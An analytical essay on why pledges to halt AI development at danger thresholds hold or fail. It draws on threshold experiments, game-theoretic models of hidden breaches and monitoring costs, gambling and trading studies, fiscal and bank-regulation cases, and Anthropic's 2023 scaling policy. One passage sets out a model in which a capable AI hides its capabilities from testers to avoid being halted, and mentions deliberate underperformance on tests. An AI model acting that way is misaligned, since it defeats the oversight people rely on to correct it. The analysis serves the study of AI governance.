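| What the group did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Chips pledged (average per group) | Chips bought (average per group) | Members who bought fewer than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 | 2% |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 | 2% |
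| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 | 75% |

Groups that did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than groups that did, but bought about half as many chips. Only four of those twenty groups bought enough to have any chance of escaping the loss, and all four lost on the spin of the wheel. The two groups that knew the threshold and still failed each did so because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

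These results suggest that a pledge to halt can hold when people are unsure how bad a disaster would be, but not when they are unsure where the threshold is. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because the students played once for small sums and paid into a common total instead of holding back. But the arithmetic applies more widely. If everyone knows the threshold, the last unit of restraint prevents the whole loss, whereas if the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, each unit only slightly lowers the chance of that loss.

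By the same arithmetic, the students would need to know the threshold to within a range at most about 16 chips wide. If the range is w chips wide, a member gains by buying a €1 chip only when 15/w + 0.05 is at least 1. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line. No group avoided the loss when the range was 140 to 160 or wider, but four in ten did when it was 145 to 155, the only range they tried that was narrower than 16 chips.

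A warning that arrives late has to be just as precise to increase cooperation. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent the loss. The paper also cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so an imprecise threshold may still be worth naming.

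### The grey zone

Tests of AI models seem far less precise than this. Karnofsky's February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet make a widely convincing case that it is high. He thinks this zone may be vast and expects Anthropic to be in it for a long time, as it already was with chemical and biological weapons. He now thinks he was mistaken to imagine a single line that developers would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of global action.

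When tests don't establish whether risk is high or low, a developer's obligation depends on what its pledge requires it to prove. If it pledged to halt unless tests show low risk, it must halt for as long as the uncertainty lasts, which could be years, whereas a pledge to halt once tests show high risk doesn't yet require anything.

The second promise is better in the earlier example, where the danger was either 2 or 18 per cent. Continuing was right only for someone at least 84 per cent sure that the danger was low, so a lack of proof that it was low was a reason to stop.

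But the example assumes that a halt removes the danger, which is not true if rivals continue. The grey zone therefore does the most damage when a halt works only if others join it, because a worried developer must then also convince people who have reasons to disagree.

### The incentive not to declare

A developer may not want to announce what it has found, even when the evidence is clear to it. Anthropic's old policy had two higher thresholds, one for help with weapons of mass destruction and one for automating AI research, and the company's leaders thought its models might well reach them within about two years. Karnofsky understood that declaring either threshold reached would have obliged the company to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could have been extremely damaging to the company and would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude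 that the models lacked those abilities and that the company's safeguards were on track, though he does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. He was defending the decision to drop the promise, so he had a reason to stress its drawbacks, but he was also admitting a weakness in his own company's risk assessments.

The bond calculation shows how strong this incentive is. If only the company in the opening example runs the tests, and it faces a penalty of 60 when caught hiding a crossing, it will declare a crossing only if outsiders would discover more than half of undeclared ones. Penalizing only a company that declares a crossing and then continues would make silence more attractive.

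If a declaration required only new safeguards costing 5, the same penalty would be enough to deter concealment as long as outsiders discovered more than about 8 per cent of undeclared crossings. Karnofsky makes a similar argument for the new policy. He expects honest risk reports to be easier when an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a severe consequence. The drawback is that a declaration no longer leads to a halt.

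Having an outsider run the tests removes the company's discretion, but the AI system itself might still produce a misleading result. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a test of whether an AI is highly capable. In the model, people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it, but such systems are rare enough that people let an AI continue if the test gives them no information. The model also gives the AI a goal, meaning only what the system reliably acts to bring about.

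Let V be what continuing is worth by the standard of that goal, c what the AI loses by hiding a capability, and η the chance that testers detect this. If c is less than (1 − η)V, every highly capable AI hides its capability in every pure-strategy equilibrium of the model. If V is 100 and c is 10, testers would need to catch at least 90 per cent of attempts to prevent this. The result holds whether or not the AI's aims match people's, since an AI with good aims may also achieve more of them by continuing. Testers then learn nothing from a reassuring result, and concealment is not evidence of bad aims.

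Mohseni advises against making a halt depend on capability alone. An if-then commitment partly follows this advice, because work resumes once the safeguards are in place. If the AI would lose only 20 from a temporary halt, instead of 100, testers could prevent concealment by catching half of all attempts. But if nobody knows how to build the safeguards, the halt has no foreseeable end and the AI again has an incentive to hide its capabilities. The argument is theoretical. Its main empirical support is that researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, which does not show that models do so to avoid a halt.

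Another argument against thresholds is that developers might pass today's without halting, as they passed earlier points where people might have wanted them to stop. In 2020, people might have said that AI development should halt when models could, for example, hold a conversation that passes for human or write working software. Models have since acquired these abilities, and developers did not halt, though nobody had promised to.

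People may have ignored the old thresholds because they learned that these abilities were less dangerous than they had supposed, which would have been sensible. Or they may have grown used to each new ability as it came. The abilities improved gradually, so no developer ever had to admit that its latest model was different in kind from the one before. A pledge can guard against this by naming a particular test and score, though the test may turn out to measure the wrong thing.

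To catch a breach, outsiders must learn both that a model has reached the threshold and that work on it has continued. If they have an even chance of learning the first, and then an even chance of learning the second, they catch one breach in four, so the bond in the opening example must exceed 120 rather than 60. Similarly, a rival who sees a developer continue may not know whether the developer has broken its pledge or decided that its model is still below the threshold.

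### How long a breach can stay hidden

Even if everyone agrees where the threshold is, a developer could continue in secret, because it can train a stronger model long before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to their model of two firms and a moving safety line. Each firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time L and only then brings in profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival.

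Both firms start by pacing with the line, and each continues unless it sees that the other has gone faster, in which case it races forever. If one firm breaks the agreement, its rival learns of the breach only after a time L, and the rival's own faster work takes another L to reach the market. The rival's products therefore keep improving at the old pace for a period of length L after the extra progress first goes on sale.

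What that head start is worth follows from the numbers used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.7). While the rival's products improve only at speed g, the offender's profit grows at α − βg = 1.5. After subtracting the discount rate of 3 and the hazard of 0.7, the value of each moment's profit shrinks at a rate of 2.2. Once the rival's faster work reaches the market, the offender's profit grows at only α − β = 1, so the rate becomes 2.7. As a multiple of the firm's initial profit, the breach is worth

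B(L) = (1 − exp(−2.2L))/2.2 + exp(−2.2L)/2.7.

The first term is the value of the head start, and the second is the value of the race that follows. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the agreement survives as long as B(L) is no higher than 0.4. Setting B(L) = 0.4 gives exp(−2.2L) = 0.648, so L ≈ 0.197. The longest lag the agreement can survive is therefore about 0.20 of the model's time units.

If the rival responded at once, the breach would be worth 0.370, the ordinary value of racing. With a lag of 0.3, it is worth 0.411, and if the rival never found out, it would be worth 0.455. The offender gains because it pulls ahead by (1 − g)L during the lag, and the rival cannot close that gap once both firms are racing at full speed.

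The same calculation for other constant hazards gives these limits:

| Hazard while above the line | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or above | Any lag |

Detection therefore matters only when the danger is in the middle range. When the danger is low, both firms prefer to race even if each can see everything the other does. When it is high enough, a firm would not race even if its rival never responded.

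The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If the unit were a year, the limit at a hazard of 0.7 would be about ten weeks. If growth, discounting and danger all proceeded twice as fast, the limit would be five weeks, so detection has to speed up along with the technology.

These limits come from the weaker test of Nash equilibrium, but the threat behind them is credible. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the middle range, a firm that detects a breach does best to race, whatever it believes about its rival's hidden work. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee it.

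An embedded evaluator, an outside specialist who works inside a developer and follows its unreleased models, could shorten the lag before a rival learns of a breach. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an organisation that might do this. Suppose that firms release models after a lag of 0.3, which is too long to deter a breach at a hazard of 0.7. If evaluators told the rival about a breach within 0.1, the rival would start racing sooner. The breach would then be worth 0.387, less than the 0.4 from pacing, even though the firm's products would take just as long to reach the market.

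This works only if the news reaches the rival. A confidential report to the developer's own board would not shorten the lag, and neither would an evaluator who saw only some of the developer's projects. An evaluator might also help with the first problem, by testing systems for dangerous capabilities before the developer decided what to announce. In the model, unreleased systems create no danger, so the evaluator is useful only as a source of information for the rival. If an unreleased system could cause a disaster, a hidden breach would endanger everyone before anyone outside the developer knew of it.

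### Less time to respond as computing power grows

The tolerable lag in that model stays the same throughout the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the lag would shrink during a real pause. The paper considers two countries that stop improving their most advanced AI while their stocks of AI chips continue to grow. A country that breaks the agreement late in the pause has more computing power than it would have had at the start, so it advances faster and leaves its rival less time to respond.

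The effect is easiest to see when the countries are equally advanced. Suppose that research capacity doubles every year and that a secret project becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as a country could have made in the first twelve months. If the project begins d months into the pause, it needs

(12/ln 2) × ln(1 + 2^(−d/12))

months. That is twelve months at the start, about seven after a year of pausing and under four after two years. Inspectors who would have found the project in time during the first month could find it too late in the twenty-fourth.

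In Gan's main example, a follower is 6 months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods (diffusion), which slows as the gap closes. The follower would therefore take 12 months, rather than 6, to catch a leader that stopped. If both pause, the gap between their models stays constant, but the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years. A leader that watched only the gap would not notice this change.

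The leader has to find the breach and restart before the follower catches up. If the follower secretly resumes work a year into the pause, when catching up takes 8.6 months, and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower is already ahead. Finding out after ten months would have been soon enough at the start of the pause, when catching up took longer.

### What monitoring has to cost

More intensive monitoring can make up for having less time to catch a breach, but only if the countries accept the burden it imposes. In Gan's game, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A country that breaks out and meets no response gets 3.2, while one that keeps waiting as its rival advances gets 0.6. Monitoring produces reports of a breach at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of catching a breach within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). A country caught in time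 ends up in the open race.

Breaking the agreement therefore has an expected value of 1.0 + 2.2 × exp(−mw). To keep this no higher than 2.5, the monitoring must satisfy

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

Each country loses 27m to the monitoring and gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together these conditions require w to be at least 6.9 months.

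| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (reports per month) | Value of cooperating, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months, when its value falls below the 1.0 that each country expects from an open race. That period shrinks to 10.9 months if restarting is delayed by two months, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If both countries also agreed to do the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months, because cooperating would be safer and worth more.

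At the start, monitoring detects only about 32 per cent of breaches in time. This is enough to deter a breach by making it unprofitable on average, but a country that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Countries closer in strength have less time. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much research capacity as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. That would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would make any agreement impossible at the example's costs. Competing AI companies may be closer in strength than the two countries in the main example, so their agreements could be harder to monitor.

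The dates depend on chosen numbers, including a fixed twelve-month limit for answering a breach by the leader. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in its underlying model of technical progress, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower advanced would fall behind for a time but still reach the most advanced level first. The shortening of catch-up time is a more robust result, since it requires only that research capacity grow. This cause of shortening would disappear if the agreement also stopped the growth of computing power and research did not become more productive in other ways.

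Inspectors can at least count chips and visit data centres. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, relies on this in its proposal Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China would declare their computing power, admit inspectors and run training only in audited facilities. The pause would last five years, so at the example's costs the monitoring would become too expensive long before it ended.

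### When restarting is a credible reply

Discovering a breach in time deters it only if the injured country would then restart development. In Gan's game, restarting gives that country a share of control over the outcome but raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent. After allowing for that chance, the share of control is worth 1.2 to the country. The extra development lowers its payoff by 0.6, and the added danger lowers the expected value of everything else it cares about by 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the country would restart, which makes its threat to do so credible.

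With the other numbers unchanged, the threat to restart is credible only if the chance of disaster in an open race is below about 53 per cent. Above that, the country that discovered the breach would rather wait and let its rival go ahead. The rival can work this out beforehand, so better monitoring would not deter it.

Gan finds this problem using the AI Futures Project's risk estimates, which give a race from the start of the pause an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has made a race survivable enough. By month 10.4, the follower's catch-up time has shortened so much that the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing for only about four months. With a lower estimate of 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation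 is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

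## What people and institutions did at stopping points they had set

People sometimes continue past a stopping point they set themselves, even when they have no rival and know they have reached it. Economists have two main explanations, and experiments and trading records show how common this is. Governments have also written numerical stopping points into law, and three well-documented cases show what officials did on reaching them.

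### One more day

The company that counted anything not immediate at half its value showed what economists call present bias. It faced only one decision, but when a company decides every day whether to stop, present bias can lead it to postpone stopping indefinitely.

Suppose a pastime gives someone 5 units of pleasure each day and does 8 units of harm later, and he counts future pleasure and harm at half their value. On Monday he plans to give it up on Friday, because Friday's pleasure counts as 2.5 and the resulting harm as 4. On Friday the pleasure counts in full, so he compares 5 with 4 and carries on for one more day. He expects to stop on Saturday, because Saturday's pleasure and harm still count as 2.5 and 4. If he repeats this for thirty days, he ends up 90 units worse off without ever having decided to abandon the plan.

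On the Monday, he would have paid up to 45 units to be locked out for those thirty days. A fine of just over 1 unit a day would also stop him if he had to pay it immediately. If he could pay later, he would give the fine half as much weight, so it would have to exceed 2 units a day. Therefore, penalties that take years to reach a pledger with this bias must be larger than the simple bond calculation suggests.

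Present bias makes a person continue an activity whether it has been going well or badly. Gamblers behave differently after winning than after losing, and this difference needs another explanation.

### A plan that loses its appeal halfway

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give too much weight to unlikely outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people treat a 25 per cent chance of a gain as about 29 per cent, but an even chance as only about 42 per cent for a gain and 45 per cent for a loss.

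Suppose a gambler can make up to two even bets of $10 and, for now, that he feels no extra pain from losing. A single bet looks slightly bad to him, because he values it at 0.42 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = −0.3. But he could plan to make the second bet only if he wins the first. That plan gives him a 25 per cent chance of winning $20, a 25 per cent chance of breaking even and a 50 per cent chance of losing $10. He values it at 0.29 × 20 − 0.45 × 10 = 1.3, so he starts.

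| After the first bet | Stopping counts as | Betting again counts as | The plan | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has won $10 | 10 | 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 | Bet again | Stops |
| He has lost $10 | −10 | −0.45 × 20 = −9 | Stop | Bets again |

He does the opposite of what he planned in both cases, although he has learned only the result of a coin toss he had allowed for. The $20 prize appealed to him because he gave too much weight to the small chance of winning it. Once he has won the first bet, his chance of winning the $20 is even, so the prize loses that extra appeal.

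In *A Model of Casino Gambling*, Barberis (2012) showed that this reasoning can explain why people enter casinos that offer only even bets with no expected profit. He computed the best plans for up to five bets under more than 8,000 combinations of assumptions. Gamblers in the model typically planned to leave if they were losing, but then stayed when they lost and left when they won. If a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the two-bet plan is no longer worth starting, but a longer series can be, because it can offer a rarer and larger prize.

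In Barberis's model the gambler eventually stops, because with few bets left he can no longer plan for a small chance of a large win. *Until the Bitter End* (Ebert and Strack, 2015) removed the limit on the number of bets. Suppose a casino always offers a $1 bet with a 5 per cent chance of winning $19. The gambler treats the 5 per cent chance as if it were about 13 per cent, which makes the bet attractive even if a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If he loses, he values stopping at −2.25 and betting again at about −1.5, so he bets again. He keeps telling himself that he will stop if he loses a little more, but after each loss a new plan of the same kind looks better than stopping. Ebert and Strack proved that a gambler who doesn't foresee his own changes of mind never stops as long as such bets are available, even if they lose money on average, so in a casino he goes on until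 he is bankrupt.

They took this as evidence that the theory gives unreasonable answers when applied to a series of decisions, not as a realistic forecast, and noted that the prediction does not hold where the available bets are large and roughly even. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that the gambler may stop if he can leave the decision to chance, for instance with a coin toss. At the other extreme, according to *Never, Ever Getting Started*, the theory predicts that a person who foresees his changes of mind but can't bind himself never takes any risk, however large the expected gain. Real people fall in between, so experiments are a better guide to how often they stop.

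### Planned exits and actual ones

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (a 2023 working paper by Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025) compared people's plans for stopping with what they did. In the main laboratory experiment, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents on an even chance of doubling or losing it. One group could bet once. A second started with $13 and could bet up to 26 times, stopping after any round. A third had the same series of bets, but each person first had to name a gain and a loss at which to stop. The computer enforced those limits, so people had a reason to name the ones they wanted.

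In the group with enforced limits, 84 per cent of those who placed a bet planned to stop sooner after losing than after winning. On average, they planned to stop at a loss of about $4.20 or a gain of about $8. People in the group without limits were instead more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it, by more than 20 percentage points.

The enforced limits also made people more likely to start. Of the 99 people who had them, 94 placed the first bet, a rate 13 percentage points higher than in the group that was free to stop at any time. Some people apparently knew they would not stop as planned and took the risk only when the limit would force them to stop. A binding promise to stop can therefore increase the risk people take, because it makes starting look safer.

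People can be as willing to start a risky activity under a non-binding limit as under a binding one, yet carry on when they reach it. In a further experiment, 149 people set limits, and half of them then learned that they could ignore theirs. This half were about as willing to start as those whose limits were binding, but 81 per cent continued when they reached their limit. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". Regulators or customers who allow a risky activity because of a pledge to halt may be making the same mistake about whether the pledger will stop.

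To someone who watched only a few people, abandoning a planned stop would usually have seemed to work out well. Under the planned limits, 49 per cent of people would have ended with a loss and 40 per cent with a gain. Those who were free to choose ended with a loss 36 per cent of the time and a gain 48 per cent of the time. Because the bets were fair, these more frequent gains were offset by larger losses when people did lose.

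The same pattern appeared among 187,521 customers of an online broker who traded between 2013 and 2015, mostly betting on exchange rates with borrowed money. The broker required them to set a gain limit and a loss limit for every position, but let them revise either one or close the position early. The largest group, 46 per cent of traders, habitually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit. When a position was losing, the traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they usually sold before it reached the gain limit. Measured against the trader's own money, the typical gain limit was 3.9 percentage points further away than the loss limit when the position opened. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

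News might explain some of these revisions, but half of all positions lasted less than four hours, which left little time for news to arrive. In the laboratory, everyone knew the odds, so nobody could learn anything relevant. Present bias does not fit either, because it gives no reason to treat gains and losses differently. However, the laboratory experiments compared different people, the stakes were a few dollars, and nobody was deciding for an organisation.

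One small variation suggests that how the choice is presented matters. After the first bet, Heimer and colleagues asked another 160 people how much they would be willing to lose or gain in total, instead of whether they wanted to bet again. They went back to accepting much larger gains than losses, whether they had just won or lost. A board at a danger threshold might likewise stay closer to its original plan if it asks how much total risk it is prepared to run instead of whether to take the next step.

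### The American deficit targets

In 1985, Congress set itself a series of stopping points in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. The act set a limit on the federal deficit that fell each year, and it provided for automatic spending cuts, called a sequester, if Congress did not pass laws that brought the deficit below the limit (Budget Counsel, 2016). The deficit was supposed to reach zero in 1991.

The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that Congress would prefer to agree on better ones. The rule came due every autumn, around the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, apart from 1986, when the cuts took effect in March. It led to three sequesters:

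| Fiscal year | Deficit limit | Actual deficit | Cuts first ordered | What became of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | $221 billion | $11.7 billion | They took effect |
| 1988 | $144 billion | $155 billion | $20.0 billion | A budget agreement cancelled them |
| 1990 | $100 billion | $221 billion | $16.1 billion | A later law reduced them to $4.55 billion |

Only the smallest of the three sequesters (automatic spending cuts) took effect in full. The Congressional Research Service's *Budget Sequesters* concludes that the deficit targets "proved to be ineffective on the whole", since the deficit in these years exceeded the limit by an average of about $60 billion. The deficit exceeded the original limits by even more, because Congress had raised them in 1987 and moved the date for a balanced budget to 1993. The original limit for 1990 was $36 billion.

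The trigger was easy to avoid because it depended on a forecast. The Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* describes how the president's budget office estimated the coming year's deficit each August, and how the size of the cuts depended on such estimates. An optimistic economic forecast could bring the estimated deficit under the limit, and if the actual deficit turned out larger, the law did not require anyone to make up the difference. In 1990 a recession and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks pushed the deficit far above the estimate. The full $16.1 billion in cuts would have covered about 13 per cent of that year's overshoot.

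The original act gave the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the final say on the size of the cuts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that he could not exercise that power because Congress could dismiss him. The 1987 law gave the power to the president's budget office, whose director the president can dismiss at will. The official who declared a breach therefore worked for one of the politicians who would have to accept the cuts.

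By the autumn of 1990, the $64 billion deficit limit for the following year implied cuts several times larger than any Congress had accepted. Congress and President George H. W. Bush instead replaced the targets with the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, part of a package that reduced the deficit immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*, the act's rules were meant to preserve savings Congress had just made, whereas the old targets were meant to force it to make savings later. The new rules capped some kinds of spending and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. Congress could comply by controlling its own decisions, without offsetting the effects of a recession. The rules were to last five years, but Congress extended them twice.

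### The European 3 per cent limit

Countries that adopted the euro promised to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had pressed for, added deadlines and penalties. A country that exceeded the limit would receive a recommendation to correct its deficit, then a formal notice with specific measures. If it still did not act, it would have to make an interest-free deposit, which could become a fine after two years. With a deficit of 4 per cent, the deposit would have been 0.3 per cent of national output, or roughly €6.5 billion for Germany.

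Germany and France both exceeded the 3 per cent deficit limit in 2002, and by late 2003 each had a deficit of about 4 per cent. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, found that neither had done enough and recommended that the finance ministers move both countries towards a formal notice. The ministers voted on 25 November 2003 and did not adopt the recommendations. They suspended the procedure and accepted promises from both governments to get below 3 per cent by 2005.

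The two governments argued that deeper cuts would damage economies that were already stagnating. The Commission accepted part of this argument and had also proposed extending the deadline to 2005. The dispute was over whether the new deadline would carry the force of a formal notice, the last step before penalties.

The voting rules made refusal likely. A country could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. The notice to Germany needed 40 of the 60 weighted votes held by the other euro countries. France and Italy held 20, so they needed only one more country to block it. Other ministers could also expect to be in the same position one day, so they had reason to prefer a lenient precedent.

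The European Commission took the EU's finance ministers to the European Court of Justice for suspending the deficit procedure against France and Germany. In July 2004 the court ruled that the ministers could not suspend the procedure on their own terms, but also that nobody could compel them to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 the governments revised the Stability and Growth Pact, allowing longer deadlines and more reasons for exceeding the deficit limit. Germany missed the 2005 deadline as well, and neither country paid a fine.

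Since 2011, a fine that the European Commission proposes for a euro country takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. Fines therefore no longer need majority support, but the Commission has also been reluctant to punish countries. In 2016, after ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, the Commission proposed fines of zero.

### Closing banks before their money runs out

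Regulators had shown the same reluctance towards weak American banks in the 1980s. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 72 banks that had difficulty meeting minimum capital standards. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with the banks informally. About half the banks neither raised more capital nor corrected the causes of the shortage. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" that would force them to act.

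In December 1991, Congress created a version of this called prompt corrective action. A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold all its assets and paid its debts. The law sorts banks into five classes by their capital and requires harsher measures as capital falls. A bank with too little must produce a plan to raise more. If a bank's tangible capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days, while it should still have enough to repay depositors. They can choose another course only if both the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, agree and record their reasons. This exception is close to the escape clause with an outside judge described earlier.

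The rule had its first severe test after 2007. On average, fewer than 10 banks a quarter were below the required levels in 2006 and 2007, compared with about 132 from 2008 to the third quarter of 2010. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) traced what happened to the 569 banks that fell below them over the whole period:

| Outcome by the third quarter of 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still short of capital or on the regulators' list of problem banks | 223 |
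| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in either kind of trouble | 30 |

Regulators seem largely to have done what the law required. The inspectors general who examined their conduct concluded that they had implemented the rule appropriately, and blamed its limited effect on its reliance on capital and the sudden downturn (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). But the rule was meant to prevent losses to the insurance fund, and all 270 failures caused one. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as those from 25 banks that failed without going through the procedure.

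The 157 banks that failed in 2010 had assets of about $93 billion and cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $24 billion, or about 26 per cent of those assets. A bank that closes with capital of 2 per cent should cost the fund almost nothing if its accounts are right, so losses that large suggest that many of the banks had been insolvent well before their accounts showed it. Bad loans and poor management usually appear long before a bank writes down its capital, so by the time its capital is low enough to trigger action, the bank may be beyond saving. Of the failed banks that went through the procedure, nearly half failed within two quarters of first falling short of the capital requirement.

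Regulators had often noticed the trouble earlier. According to GAO, more than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year before failing. The law allowed regulators to act at that stage but did not oblige them to, and they often did nothing or waited until the final days. Much like their predecessors in the 1980s, they hesitated when the decision was left to their judgement, although they did close banks when a numerical threshold required it.

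Regulators told GAO that the rule made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital, and the fund's losses might have been higher without it. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the rule, mainly by adjusting required capital for each bank's risks, raising it, or adding an earlier trigger, such as loan quality.

### Who decided, who paid and who could change the rule

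Not knowing where the threshold lay defeated the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, but it cannot explain what happened here, because each rule named an exact figure. The rules differed in who had to act on it:

| | American deficit targets | European deficit limit | American bank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declared a breach | The president's budget office, from 1987 | Finance ministers, on the Commission's advice | The bank's regulator, using figures the bank reported |
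| Who bore the cost of acting | People who relied on the programmes, and the politicians they voted for | The government in breach and its citizens | The bank's owners and managers |
| Who could change the rule | Congress and the president | The governments it applied to | Congress, but neither the banks nor their regulators |

In the two deficit cases, the penalties were large on paper, but the people who would have suffered could prevent enforcement. Congress could cancel its own cuts by passing another law, and European governments could refuse to vote for penalties. By contrast, a bank could not vote to stay open, and its regulator lost no money by closing it.

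This suggests that a halt is more likely when somebody else makes the decision, but the bank rule shows that this achieves little if the threshold measures the wrong thing or comes too late. Regulators took the promised action and the losses still occurred. The number that triggered action came from the bank's own accounts, so the owners could influence when regulators acted, though not what they did. A developer that runs its own capability tests has the same influence over timing.

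Three cases can't show how often such rules hold. All three are famous partly because they disappointed people, and a limit that everyone respects rarely leads to a crisis or an official inquiry. The cases also differ in ways beyond the three listed in the table. Closing one small bank is much easier than cutting a national budget during a recession, and regulators might have been less firm with a bank whose failure threatened the economy. During the same crisis, the government used emergency powers to support some of the largest banks.

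None of those who made these commitments faced a rival that could win outright. Germany could cut its deficit first without risking permanent domination by France, and a regulator could close one bank without letting another take over the whole industry. The deficit rules failed under much weaker pressure than the sceptics expect in a race to build powerful AI. But these governments also had less reason to stop than a developer that believed its next model might cause immediate disaster, because a few more years of borrowing posed no such threat.

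## What AI developers did with their pledges to pause, 2023 to 2026

Unlike governments with deficit limits, AI developers that pledged to halt faced the risk that a rival would win outright while they paused. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, before declaring that it had reached either of the thresholds its leaders expected to force a halt. After slowing parts of its work for several weeks, OpenAI placed a model at the highest danger level in its own framework in September 2026, and then released the model.

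### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic made its pledge to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and each higher level called for stricter precautions. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

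Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its models hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before it released one, experts had to have tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model. If its models advanced faster than these precautions, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic tried to make sure that it would stop in time. It measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous, and it promised to test again after every fourfold increase. If a model narrowly missed triggering a test, its effective compute could grow almost fourfold before the next one and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

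Anthropic would stop training if a test was triggered. If it decided that the test had been too cautious, it could resume training after writing a new one and amending the policy. Otherwise, training would stay stopped until the company had defined the next safety level and put in place the protections that level required. If a model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

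Anthropic ran the tests itself and judged whether they were too cautious. It could also amend the policy if its board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The pledge therefore had the weakness of an escape clause that the pledger interprets, although Anthropic had to publish each amendment before acting on it.

The 2023 policy was unusually firm in two other ways. Anthropic ruled out treating a risk as acceptable just because other companies' models posed it too. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. Income from existing models raises a company's payoff from halting (40 in the opening example) and so reduces the 30 it would gain by continuing.

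### A wider exception in 2024

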